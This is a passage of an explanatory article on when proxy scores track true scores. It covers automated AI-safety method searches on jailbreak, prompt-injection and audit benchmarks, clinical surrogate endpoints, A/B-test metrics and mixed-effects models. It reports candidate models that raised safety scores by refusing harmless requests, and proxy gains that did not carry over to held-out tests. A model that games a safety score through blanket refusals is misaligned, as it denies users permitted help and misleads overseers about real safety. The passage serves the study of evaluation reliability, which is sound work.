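In the text, Chen and colleagues discuss only the two Tensor-Trust results and conclude that the method is specific to the benchmark it was optimised on. Their chart also shows the large gain on InjecAgent, so the method carried over to one test out of three. The proxy would have looked excellent to a team whose only true score was InjecAgent, but harmful to one that used only Tensor-Trust Extraction. In the main experiment, this method would have scored zero on the proxy because it made the model worse on one of the benchmarks in the geometric mean.

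A larger repeat on jailbreaks gave less mixed results. Three groups of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark of harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The team then scored each group's winner on three benchmarks that the group hadn't optimised. Each winner's average score across those three was within .03 of the untrained model's, as scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other two.

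A model can easily raise such a proxy by refusing more requests of every kind, so the jailbreak groups worked under an extra check that rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model's score for answering harmless requests fell to .06, below the check's minimum of .58.

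These experiments test only the winner from each group, so they measure how much of a large proxy gain carried over to other tests, not the correlation among a group's candidates. A group's better methods could be better on every benchmark even if its winner gained almost nothing outside the benchmark it optimised.

### Using the audit itself as the proxy

A further experiment replaced the benchmarks with the audit. Twelve agents worked for seven days on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model. Petri rated every candidate on ten kinds of harmful behaviour, and the agents saw a combined score from 0 to 100.

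For the smaller model, the best candidate that passed every check scored 21.6. The highest-scoring candidate overall reached 48.0, but the team rejected it for refusing harmless requests. It was safer than the best accepted candidate on nine of the ten kinds of behaviour. Every candidate that scored between these two failed the same check. For the larger model, the best accepted candidate scored 38.7, and all twelve candidates that scored higher refused too much. The top four also did significantly worse at school arithmetic.

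If the true score combines safety and usefulness, the proxy clearly fails at the highest scores in these two runs. Among candidates that scored below the winner, the checks detected no downside to a higher score, but every higher score above the winner's came with more refusals. The average increase in refusals was small. On a scale from 1 to 10, the candidate that scored 48.0 had a rating of 1.87 for unnecessary refusals, compared with 1.05 for the winner and 1.01 for the untrained model. Whether a much safer model is worth the extra refusals depends on how a team weighs safety against usefulness, which can't be determined from the audit score or the check.

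In the same study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 also searched for training data to improve a model close to production, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Their best candidate closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full safety training. The agents had optimised the audit score, so 65% is a proxy result and may overstate how close the two models are on a measure that nobody optimised. In an earlier Anthropic study of automated researchers, from April 2026, the winning method gave no significant gain on a production model, which is a reason for caution here.

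### The order of the candidates as a hidden cause

A search run has a time trend because the agents learn from earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues saw its effect when they examined whether more complicated methods work better. They had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every method from 1 to 100. Over a whole run, complexity correlated with the proxy score, but later methods tended to be both more complex and higher-scoring. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation was weaker or changed sign.

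Neither of these quantities is a true score, but the order of candidates can inflate the correlation between a proxy and a held-out score in the same way. Training time can have this effect in a training run. A team deciding whether to optimize the proxy further should therefore compare candidates from the same stage or adjust for their order.

Rank correlations from these runs can also be high when the differences are small. For hallucination, the number of training examples had a rank correlation of .66 with the proxy score, but the lowest-scoring tenth of the methods used 2,730 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 2,845, a difference of about 4%. A held-out score could have just as high a rank correlation with a proxy and still improve too little to matter.

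### A search that removed almost all of its validation error

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured proxy and true scores along a single search. They studied the speed of computer-use agents, models that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Testing these agents on a full benchmark is expensive, so the team wanted to estimate a model's full score from a small selection of the tasks.

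It gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks. The agent could change how a method selects 32 of the tasks and how it predicts a model's full score from them. The evaluator fitted each method to five of the models and predicted the score of the sixth, repeating this until each model had been held out once. The average error was the proxy score, and lower was better. The true score was the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

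Across 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Leaving out one model at a time is meant to prevent this kind of failure, and it does keep a method from fitting itself to the model it predicts. But the coding agent read the errors for all six models after every attempt and revised its method accordingly. The validation error averages only twelve predictions, two for each model, and an agent that can change both the tasks and the prediction rule can get twelve numbers right without learning anything about a new model.

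The change of .10 on the seventh model is too small to call a decline, especially with one search and one held-out model. The safe conclusion is that removing almost all of the proxy error didn't improve the held-out error. The upper half of the deception ranking is similar, in that the proxy score kept rising and the audit score didn't clearly move. The first and last errors also don't determine the correlation over the 34 candidates, since the held-out error could have improved and worsened again in between.

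Aggarwal and colleagues chose their own task-selection method through repeated leave-one-out comparisons of the same kind. The errors they report for it may therefore also be somewhat too low, though people comparing a few principled methods have less room to overfit than an agent that rewrites its code after every score.

### Search runs and single attempts on the same two scores

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language model write programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins attach. A good motif separates DNA that the protein binds from DNA that it doesn't. The proxy score, which the agents saw, measures how well motifs do this for 15 proteins. The true score comes from a fuller benchmark of 53 proteins, which uses random pieces of the human genome for comparison. A true score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The proxy score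 can slightly exceed 1.

Smith tested ten versions of the loop, with ten runs of each. The versions ranged from an elaborate protocol of hypotheses and written predictions to a minimal prompt. The study also includes about 200 single attempts, each by a fresh agent that wrote one program without feedback. Smith scored 256 programs saved at various points in the loop runs and 197 of the single attempts on both measures.

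In one run, a program from the start scored .816 on the full benchmark, one from the middle scored .844 and one from the end scored .699. The proxy score rose throughout the run, to a peak of 1.019. Like the gold scores in the reinforcement learning experiments, the benchmark score first rose with the proxy and later fell while the proxy kept rising.

Smith picked this run because it had the steepest collapse of the loop runs, so it isn't typical. With the minimal prompt, for instance, the full score rose from .859 to .874 in the middle of the search. But late collapses also occurred when Smith ran three published search programs (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve) on the same task. Their final programs had proxy scores around 1.0 but either scored .58 to .60 on the full benchmark or found no motifs in real data. Programs from the middle of those runs mostly scored between .83 and .87.

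Among the single attempts, whose writers never saw a score, the proxy and full scores also rose together over most of the range and diverged above a proxy score of about .87. The divergence can therefore occur without an agent learning to exploit the proxy by reading its scores and revising its code. One group of 114 programs contained a program with the highest proxy score of all and a poor full score. When Smith simulated picking the best of N programs by proxy score, the average full score of the pick fell as N grew, because a larger sample was more likely to contain that program.

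This shows that selection alone can cause a decline. But the decline in the simulation comes from a single program, which a sample of 15 would contain about one time in eight. The other group, 83 programs written from a different prompt, had no such program, and its pick improved with N until it levelled off. It is hard to estimate from one case in 197 how often a set of single attempts contains a program like this.

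### Choosing between whole runs

Each single attempt is a complete run with one candidate, so the correlation between proxy and true scores across attempts is a between-run correlation. In Smith's plot, it is positive except among the highest scores.

The results from the longer runs are less favourable. Three CodeEvolve runs with the same design had peak proxy scores between about .84 and .92, and their full scores were in the opposite order. The run with the lowest peak proxy score produced the best program in the whole study, with a full score of .882. A team that kept only the run with the highest proxy score would have discarded that program. This is weak evidence, however, because three runs would fall into exactly the opposite order one time in six if the two scores were unrelated.

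The versions of the loop also differed much more on the proxy than on the full benchmark:

| Source of the programs | Typical best proxy score | Best full score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | .891 | .874 |
| Elaborate protocol | .803 | .877 |
| Single attempts (best of 15) | .846 | .876 |

The proxy scores are averages over runs, or over simulated samples in the last row. Each full score belongs to the best program that Smith found by ranking programs on the full benchmark, which a team without that benchmark couldn't have done. So we can't use the table to work out what score a team would get by following the proxy, but it does suggest that a lead of .09 on the proxy didn't indicate better programs.

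Chen and colleagues repeated their searches on sycophancy and power seeking with a rule that admitted only sufficiently novel methods, which allows two comparisons between runs on both proxy and audit scores. For sycophancy, the run with the rule reached a higher proxy score, 34% against 23%, but its winner did worse on the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, both runs reached a proxy score of 41%, but the winner from the run with the rule was far safer. The rule may have led the agents to kinds of method that the benchmarks measure less accurately, so the two scores might well agree better across runs of the same design.

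The same team could measure this with its existing runs. It ran 21 searches on jailbreaks alone, all with the same small model and differing only in whether the agents started from human ideas. It compared them by proxy score. Auditing the 21 winners would give a between-run correlation for runs that differ in little besides chance.

*Scientist World* reports between-run Spearman correlations of .57 and .69 between gains in a training phase and gains on held-out tests. If the gains are roughly normally distributed, the run with the larger training gain in a pair also has the larger held-out gain about 70% and 75% of the time, respectively.

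*InferenceEvolve* has a validation table in which some correlations cover only three or four final runs and another covers 76 re-evaluated checkpoints. These correlations come from different datasets and use different measures, which could explain any difference between them, so the table can't be used to compare within-run and between-run correlation. The correlations over final runs are also very uncertain because there are so few runs.

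### Which studies measured both levels

| Study | Candidates of the same run, on both scores | Different runs, on both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Four methods for deception and four for prompt injection | One pair of runs for sycophancy and one for power seeking |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 34 methods from one search | None |
| Smith | 256 programs from about 100 runs | The same runs, and 197 single attempts |
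| *Scientist World* | None reported here | Correlations of .57 and .69 |

Chen and colleagues have some evidence both within and between runs, but for different kinds of behaviour, so the two can't be compared. Only Smith scored many candidates within runs, as well as many separate runs, on the same task with the same pair of measures. Smith's published evidence is mainly plots and selected programs. With the scores of all 256 programs, an analyst could compute both correlations and check whether their signs differ.

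In Smith's experiments, how high the proxy scores go may matter more than whether the correlation is measured within runs or across single attempts. In both cases, the proxy and true scores rose together at ordinary proxy scores and diverged near the top. But almost all the single attempts stayed below .87 on the proxy, while the longest searches went past 1. The same proxy could therefore correlate positively with the true score across single attempts and negatively over the later part of a long run, because the long run reaches scores at which the proxy no longer tracks it.

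## Two-level evidence from medicine, psychology and online experiments

Few machine-learning studies have measured proxy and true scores at two levels. Medicine, psychology and online experimentation have done so for longer. Medicine and online experimentation also use a third correlation, between an intervention's effect on the proxy and its effect on the true score.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised the death rate

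Clinical trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint* in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival, because doctors can measure the surrogate sooner. The surrogate endpoint is the proxy score, and the outcome is the true score.

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why doctors wanted to suppress them. An extra beat comes before the left ventricle has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. Patients with many extra beats were also more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that made the beats less frequent.

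The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this prevented sudden death. As *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes, it compared three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) with a placebo. The doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after an average of ten months:

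| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had improved the proxy in every participant, yet patients on them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

The correlation among patients was still real. Goldstein and colleagues found in 1995 that CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of an arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A likely reason is that healthier hearts both respond better to the drugs and keep beating longer. A doctor could therefore use the response to predict which patients were more likely to survive, but not to decide whether to keep prescribing the drug.

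A smaller trial of another heart drug, lorcainide, had the same pattern, although its proxy result is less secure. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among patients with a heart recording at week six, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. But patients who had died had no week-six recording. If we count each death as a severe arrhythmia, the figures become 11 of 33 on the drug and 14 of 35 on placebo, and most of the drug's advantage disappears. Averaging the proxy over only the training runs that reached the last step can bias a comparison of recipes in the same way, if most of the runs that collapsed came from one recipe.

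The harm also depended on the patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* argues that the CAST result doesn't extend to people whose arrhythmia starts above the ventricles. Its evidence is that six-year survival did not differ significantly between two groups of such patients, of 236 and 154 people. This is much weaker evidence than CAST because the patients weren't randomised, but it suggests that a surrogate can fail for one group of patients without failing for all.

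### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed defining a surrogate as valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. His four conditions for checking this are that the treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the outcome, the surrogate is associated with the outcome, and the surrogate accounts for the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. The last condition means that, among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on whether they had the treatment.

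The last condition did not hold in CAST. If survival had depended only on the number of extra beats, and fewer extra beats had improved it, the drugs would have reduced deaths.

The condition is hard to verify. A trial may show no remaining difference between treated and untreated patients only because it is too small to detect one. The comparison also groups patients by something measured after treatment, which can create an association where none exists. Even if a surrogate meets all four conditions for one drug, another drug may affect the outcome in a different way.

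Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment raises the surrogate, a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this can happen. The treatment may harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Something else, such as heart health, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may raise the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it and lower it in people whose outcome does.

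The third way depends on differences between patients and needs no side effect or common cause. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 1 point in each of 90 patients whose outcome doesn't depend on the surrogate. In another 10 patients, it lowers the surrogate by 1 point, which lowers each patient's outcome by 5 points. Across all 100 patients, the average surrogate rises by 0.8 points while the average outcome falls by 0.5. Training could do the same to a language model if it raised the proxy score on many easy prompts, where every answer was already correct, and lowered it on a few hard ones.

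### One R² for patients and another for trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two numbers, which they estimated from several trials together:

- The *individual-level R²* is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after adjusting for the trial each patient was in and the treatment they had.
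- The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome, from trial to trial, that the treatment effects on the surrogate explain.

A doctor who wants a prognosis for one patient needs the correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome across patients. To decide whether to approve a drug on its surrogate result, a regulator needs to know how strongly treatment effects on the surrogate correlate with treatment effects on the true outcome across trials.

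One of their data sets comes from a trial of interferon-α for age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. The surrogate is the change in a patient's vision after six months, and the outcome is the change after a year. With only one trial, they treated its 36 centres as separate trials. The individual-level R² was .48 and the trial-level R² was .69, which correspond to correlations of about .69 and .83. The treatment's effect on six-month vision at a centre therefore predicted its effect at one year better than a patient's six-month change predicted their one-year change. However, 31% of the variation in one-year effects remained unexplained, and the estimated effects were very uncertain because the trial had only 181 patients, or about five per centre.

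The reverse also occurs. In another paper from 2000, Buyse and other colleagues combined 25 trials of chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer. Patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer. But the treatments' effects on tumour shrinkage explained less than half of the variation in their effects on survival, so a drug that shrank more tumours than another could easily fail to prolong life.

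The trial-level R² is not a between-group correlation like Robinson's. His method would correlate the centres' average vision at six months with their average vision at a year, and a centre with healthier patients would do well on both. Buyse and colleagues instead took the difference between treated and untreated patients at each centre, which removes any advantage that both share. (An R² has no sign, so anyone who uses this measure should also report whether the effects move in the same direction.)

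### Fast typists and hurried typing

Psychologists, who usually have no treatment to compare, ask whether a correlation across people also holds within one person over time. This is the same question as whether a correlation across runs also holds within a single run.

The psychologist Ellen Hamaker gave the standard illustration in 2012. People who type faster make fewer errors, because experienced typists are both quicker and more accurate. But when a given person types faster than usual, they make more errors. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* describes the same reversal as a conflict between an experiment and a survey. Forcing people to hurry increases their errors, but a survey of typists would suggest the opposite, because typing ability affects both speed and errors. In optimisation, the starting model can similarly affect both the proxy and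 true scores.

The typing example is an illustration, so it gives no idea of how common such differences are. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared the two kinds of correlation in six existing data sets in which people had reported their mood, or worn heart monitors, on many occasions. For each person, the team correlated two measures over time. It also took one observation from each person and correlated the measures across people, and repeated this for many occasions. Here are six of the nine comparisons:

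| Measures | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation from person to person | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 | .23 | .75 |
| Depressed mood and worry | .40 | .22 | .71 |
| Fear and avoidance | .23 | .23 | .46 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −.35 | .22 | −.39 |
| Positive and negative mood, people with personality disorders | .05 | .23 | .01 |
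| Positive and negative mood, low arousal | −.46 | .21 | −.66 |

In none of the nine comparisons does the average within-person correlation clearly have the opposite sign from the between-person correlation, so the typing example is not typical of these data. Fisher and colleagues count four comparisons in which the two agree and five in which they disagree. The heart measures disagree only because the team adjusted for time. Successive heartbeats resemble one another, as neighbouring checkpoints do, and after the team removed what earlier measurements predicted, the average within-person correlation weakened from −.35 to −.18.

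The correlations across people use observations from one occasion, which reflect both a person's usual level and how they felt at that moment. These correlations therefore mix the two levels, as a pooled correlation does, whereas a between-run correlation would use each person's average. For depressed mood and worry, the mixed correlation is .71 and the within-person correlation is about .40. The correlation between people's averages is probably even higher than .71, which would make the gap between the levels larger than the table suggests.

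The correlation between depressed mood and worry also varied widely between people, ranging from −.11 to .89, with a standard deviation of .22. With an average of 130 reports per person, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about .07 if the reports were independent, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between people. If runs varied this much, an average within-run correlation of .40 would be poor grounds for trusting the proxy in the next run.

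Fisher and colleagues also concluded that individuals vary far more than groups, but their comparison doesn't support this. They compared a standard deviation of .22 from person to person for the individual correlations with one of .08 from occasion to occasion for the correlations across people. Hamaker and Ryan (2019), in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, objected that the second figure mainly reflects the number of people in the sample. With 78 people and a correlation of .71, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .06. The ratio of the two figures is therefore a poor measure of how much people differ, but the range of the individual correlations remains informative.

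### Why user-level correlations mislead in online experiments

Companies test changes to their websites and apps with *A/B tests*, which show the changed version to a random group of users and the existing version to the rest. The true score, such as whether users keep their subscriptions, is usually slow to measure, so companies look for a proxy that responds within days, such as how much users watch.

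A proxy that correlates with the true score among users can still mispredict how a change in an A/B test will affect the true score, because users who differ on the proxy also differ in other ways. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more tend to buy more, but a change that makes headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

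The company needs the *effect-level correlation*, which is the correlation, across many past experiments, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the outcome. Analysts can only estimate these effects, and the errors in the two estimates are related because they come from the same users. If chance puts more enthusiastic users into the group with the changed version, both metrics will look better even if the change does nothing.

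For experiments with n users each, split equally between the two versions, Bibaut and colleagues show that on average

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance of the metrics among users

The last covariance is among users who saw the same version in the same experiment. The estimated correlation is therefore biased toward the user-level correlation that the analyst was trying to avoid. Adding more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this bias.

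Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulated 1,500 experiments in which the true effects had a variance of .01 for each metric and a correlation of .2. The noise had a variance of .02 and a correlation of .7. The correlation of the estimated effects should then be

(.01 × .2 + .02 × .7) / (.01 + .02) = .53

They call the example exaggerated, but many of the proxies in their real data have noise that correlates with the outcome's noise at about .6. The next table extends their numbers to larger experiments, and to a proxy whose true effect-level correlation is negative:

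| Users per experiment | Estimated correlation if the true one is .2 | Estimated correlation if the true one is −.2 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | .53 | .40 |
| 10 times as many | .28 | −.05 |
| 100 times as many | .21 | −.18 |

In the smallest experiments, even a proxy whose effects run opposite to the outcome's appears useful.

Bibaut and colleagues found the same kind of bias at Netflix, whose experiments include millions of people. Using 96 comparisons between a changed and an existing version, they estimated the slope of effects on a long-term metric against effects on a short-term one. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

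Their correction estimates the covariance among users, multiplies it by 4/n and subtracts the result. At Netflix, this reduced the bias by about 63%, measured against the corrected estimate from the full experiments rather than an independently known value. The correction assumes that the covariance among users is the same in every experiment. If it isn't, the analyst can multiply each user's value on one metric by the effect on the other metric estimated from everyone else in the experiment. This keeps any one user's noise from entering both sides of a product, but the computation is much slower.

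### How noise limits a good proxy

A high effect-level correlation doesn't make a proxy useful if the experiment measures the proxy poorly. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define *proxy quality* as the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome:

proxy quality = effect-level correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the proxy)

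With the simulated numbers, this is .2/√3, or about .12, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. A less noisy metric may be the better choice in a small experiment even if it is more weakly related to the outcome, while a large experiment can use a noisier metric with a stronger relation.

The team tested this on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. One candidate proxy moved significantly in 6% of the tests, and another in 37%. The first agreed much better with the significant results of the long-term metric, but its proxy quality was lower (.17, compared with .26 for the second). A weighted combination of three metrics, whose weights depend on the size of the test, had a proxy quality of .30.

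That figure is lower than it may sound. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, as they roughly are in these data, the two effects have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. For a quality of .30, that probability is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the disagreements must involve changes that hardly matter because their effects are close to zero.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to combine the proxy with a noisy measurement of the outcome, in which the weight on the proxy grows with the covariance of the true effects. If the proxy is excellent and large experiments take a lot of resources, the best plan is to run more, smaller ones.

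In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) argues for checking decisions as well as correlations. The method combines the correlation between estimated effects on the proxy and on the outcome with the share of experiments in which the two move in the same direction. It also counts how often the effect on the proxy in a segment of users has the opposite sign to the overall effect on the outcome. The best proxies led to the right decision in 100% of the simulated experiments on an advertising data set and 97% of those on a video data set.

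These results are weaker than they look. The 50 advertising experiments are random slices of a single trial, which compared showing ads with not showing them. The true effect is therefore the same in every slice, and the reported correlation of .42 across slices can only come from noise. A rule that approved every change without using any proxy would also have been right 100% of the time on the advertising data, and 97% on the video data. The method chose the same proxy as correlation alone. It may still be useful on experiments that test different changes, some good and some bad, but these data can't show that.

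### When a change of recipe counts as a treatment

A training team can run experiments of this kind. It trains several seeds with its usual recipe and several more with one change, such as a new mixture of data, from the same starting model. The difference between the two average final scores estimates the effect of the change. Here is a made-up example with three changes, each tested on a different starting model, with the proxy score first and the success rate second:

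| Starting model | Usual recipe | Changed recipe | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | .30, 24% | .34, 23% | +.04, −1 point |
| Medium | .50, 44% | .52, 45% | +.02, +1 point |
| Strong | .70, 64% | .76, 61% | +.06, −3 points |

Across the six recipe averages, the two scores correlate at .98 because stronger starting models score higher on both. The effect-level correlation is −1, so the changes that raised the proxy most had the worst effects on the true score. A team could therefore rely on the proxy to choose among the six finished models, but not to decide which changes to adopt.

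The correlation of .41 across Luo and colleagues' five robot rewards is an effect-level correlation, because all five started from the same policy. It includes shared noise, since a lucky seed can raise both scores. Seeds correspond to the users in an online experiment, but there are far fewer of them. With three seeds per recipe, the noise adds two-thirds of the covariance among seeds to the covariance of the effects.

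Two published models usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them is not an experiment of this kind. When the agents in an automated search share a leaderboard, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a team testing a change to the search would have to randomise whole searches rather than individual agents.

The amount of training also matters. A drug trial compares fixed doses, and its result may not hold at ten times the dose. Likewise, the true score can rise and then fall during a training run, so an effect measured in short runs may have the opposite sign in long ones.

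The comparison is least reliable when the change being tested is training on the proxy itself. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. Past changes to the data or the learning rate may have raised the proxy mostly by making the model better, while training on the proxy rewards anything that raises it, including its errors. Bibaut and colleagues state a related condition using *direct effects*, which reach the outcome without passing through the proxy. If these are unrelated to the effects on the proxy, the slope across experiments correctly measures the part of an effect that passes through the proxy. Exploiting the proxy's errors breaks this condition when the changes that raise the proxy most also do the most harm through direct effects. A team that plans to train on a proxy therefore needs past experiments that did the same,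 with the true score measured in each.

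## Estimating the two correlations separately with mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* is a regression in which all runs share some coefficients and each run has its own random deviations from them. It estimates the within-run slope, the between-run slope and how much the within-run slope varies between runs, all from the same data. The input has one row per checkpoint, with columns for the run, the training step, the proxy score and the true score.

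### Plotting and centring the scores

The first step is a scatter plot like the one described earlier, with a line joining each run's checkpoints in training order and a larger point marking each run's average. The lines show the within-run relation, and the trend of the larger points shows the between-run relation. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, plot made-up data for ten people with five measurements each. The two measures correlate at .96 within people but at .13 between the people's averages.

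Their plot draws parallel fitted lines, one for each person. Joining the actual checkpoints is better for optimisation runs, because parallel lines hide a run that bends or slopes differently from the others. The trend in the run averages may also depend on a single outlying run, which is worth checking.

Next, apply run-mean centring by subtracting each run's average proxy score, x̄_i, from the proxy score x_ij of each checkpoint, where i is the run and j the checkpoint. The run averages and the centred scores are uncorrelated, so each can have its own slope:

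y_ij = γ + β_W(x_ij − x̄_i) + β_B·x̄_i + u_0i + u_1i(x_ij − x̄_i) + e_ij

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y_ij | True score of checkpoint j in run i |
| γ | Intercept, which sets the overall level of the true score |
| β_W | Average within-run slope: the expected difference in true score between two checkpoints of one run whose proxy scores differ by one point |
| β_B | Between-run slope: the expected difference in average true score between two runs whose average proxy scores differ by one point |
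| u_0i | Random intercept: how far run i's average true score lies from the between-run line |
| u_1i | Random slope: how far run i's own slope lies from β_W |
| e_ij | What remains: the checkpoint's distance from its run's line |

The model assumes that u_0i and u_1i are normally distributed with mean zero, and estimates their variances. A large variance for u_1i means that the proxy tracks the true score much better in some runs than in others.

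A slope becomes a correlation when it is multiplied by the standard deviation of the proxy and divided by that of the true score. Both standard deviations must come from the same level as the slope, which means using the centred scores for the within-run slope and the run averages for the between-run slope. If the runs come in pairs with and without some change, judging that change requires the correlation between its effects on the proxy and its effects on the true score instead, as in the trial-level R².

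### The nine checkpoints by hand

In the first nine-checkpoint example, the centred proxy scores in every run are −1, 0 and +1, and the centred true scores are +1, 0 and −1. Over the three runs, the products of the two add up to −6 and the squares of the centred proxy scores add up to 6. The run averages are (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), which lie −3, 0 and +3 from the overall average on both scores, so their products and their squares both add up to 18. The slopes are

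β_W = −6/6 = −1

β_B = 18/18 = +1

pooled slope = (3 × 18 − 6)/(3 × 18 + 6) = 48/60 = .80

The pooled calculation counts each run average three times, once per checkpoint. With these slopes and γ = 0, the model fits all nine points exactly. For instance, run C has an average proxy score of 8, and its late checkpoint has a proxy score one point higher, so the model predicts a true score of 8 − 1 = 7 for that checkpoint.

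### Testing whether the two slopes differ

In 1978, the economist Yair Mundlak published an equivalent form of the model. It leaves the proxy score uncentred and adds the run's average as a second predictor. Multiplying out the terms of the first formula gives

y_ij = γ + β_W·x_ij + (β_B − β_W)·x̄_i + u_0i + u_1i(x_ij − x̄_i) + e_ij

The coefficient on the run average is now the difference between the two slopes, so testing whether it is zero tests whether the two slopes differ. In the nine-checkpoint example it is +1 − (−1) = 2. Run B's early checkpoint, (4, 6), has a true score 5 points higher than run A's late checkpoint, (3, 1). Run B's average proxy score is 3 points higher than A's, which adds 6 points to the true score, and the checkpoint's own proxy score is 1 point higher, which subtracts 1.

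The slopes may differ even if the test shows no significant difference. With few runs, the estimate of β_B is so uncertain that the test can fail to detect a difference even between slopes of opposite sign.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls Mundlak's form "unfortunately rare" because researchers usually leave out the group averages. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which compares people with reasoning models on the same puzzles, uses the form with puzzles as the groups and reports one slope within puzzles and another between them. Its data contain only one outcome for each model on each puzzle, so they can't show how a single model's scores vary together on one puzzle. Similarly, a team that has saved only the last checkpoint of each run can estimate β_B but not β_W.

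In Mundlak's form, many analysts attach the random slope to the uncentred proxy score, writing u_1i·x_ij. *On the common but problematic specification of conflated random slopes* shows that this can make slopes seem to vary more or less than they do, and can also distort the standard errors. This happens because u_1i·x_ij contains u_1i·x̄_i, which shifts the level of the whole run. If run C's slope were .5 above average, this term would also raise C's level by .5 × 8 = 4 points. A single variance would then describe both the differences in slope and part of the differences in level. Attaching the random slope to the centred score, as in both formulas above, avoids this.

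### Why uncentred scores give a blend of the slopes

The most common mixed-effects model is simpler. It has a random intercept for each run and a single slope on the uncentred proxy score:

y_ij = γ + β·x_ij + u_0i + e_ij

Its users often assume that the random intercept takes care of differences between runs, leaving β as the within-run slope. But β has to describe both relations at once. Sanders and Konold (2023), in *X Matters Too*, call the result a "blended slope" and give a formula for it:

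β = β_W + ψ(β_B − β_W)

In a pooled regression, the weight ψ is ηx², the share of the proxy's variance that lies between runs. In the random-intercept model it is

ψ = (1−ρ)·ηx² / [1 − ρ + m·ρ·(1−ηx²)]

Here m is the number of checkpoints per run, and ρ is the share of the true score's leftover variance that lies between runs. More checkpoints make the within-run evidence more precise, so they pull the blend towards β_W. Suppose the slopes are −1 within runs and +1 between them, as in the nine-checkpoint example, with ηx² = .90 and ρ = .50:

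| Checkpoints per run | Weight on the between-run slope | Slope from the random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .69 | +.38 |
| 10 | .45 | −.10 |
| 30 | .23 | −.55 |
| 300 | .03 | −.94 |

Two teams with the same runs and proxy could therefore report slopes of opposite sign because one saved checkpoints more often.

Sanders and Konold also simulated data in which the two slopes differed. When 40% of the predictor's variance lay between groups, a pooled regression underestimated the within-group slope by 39% on average, and a random-intercept model underestimated it by 4% to 14%. Centring the predictor removed the bias from both. Many analysts instead keep the pooled regression and use "cluster-robust" standard errors, which allow for the resemblance between members of a group. These change the margin of error but do not correct the biased slope.

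### Noisy runs with unequal slopes

Real checkpoints don't lie exactly on a line, and runs have different slopes. Here are four made-up runs with both features:

| Run | Proxy and true scores, in training order | Run average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 8), (3, 8), (4, 5), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (4, 6) | −1.1 |
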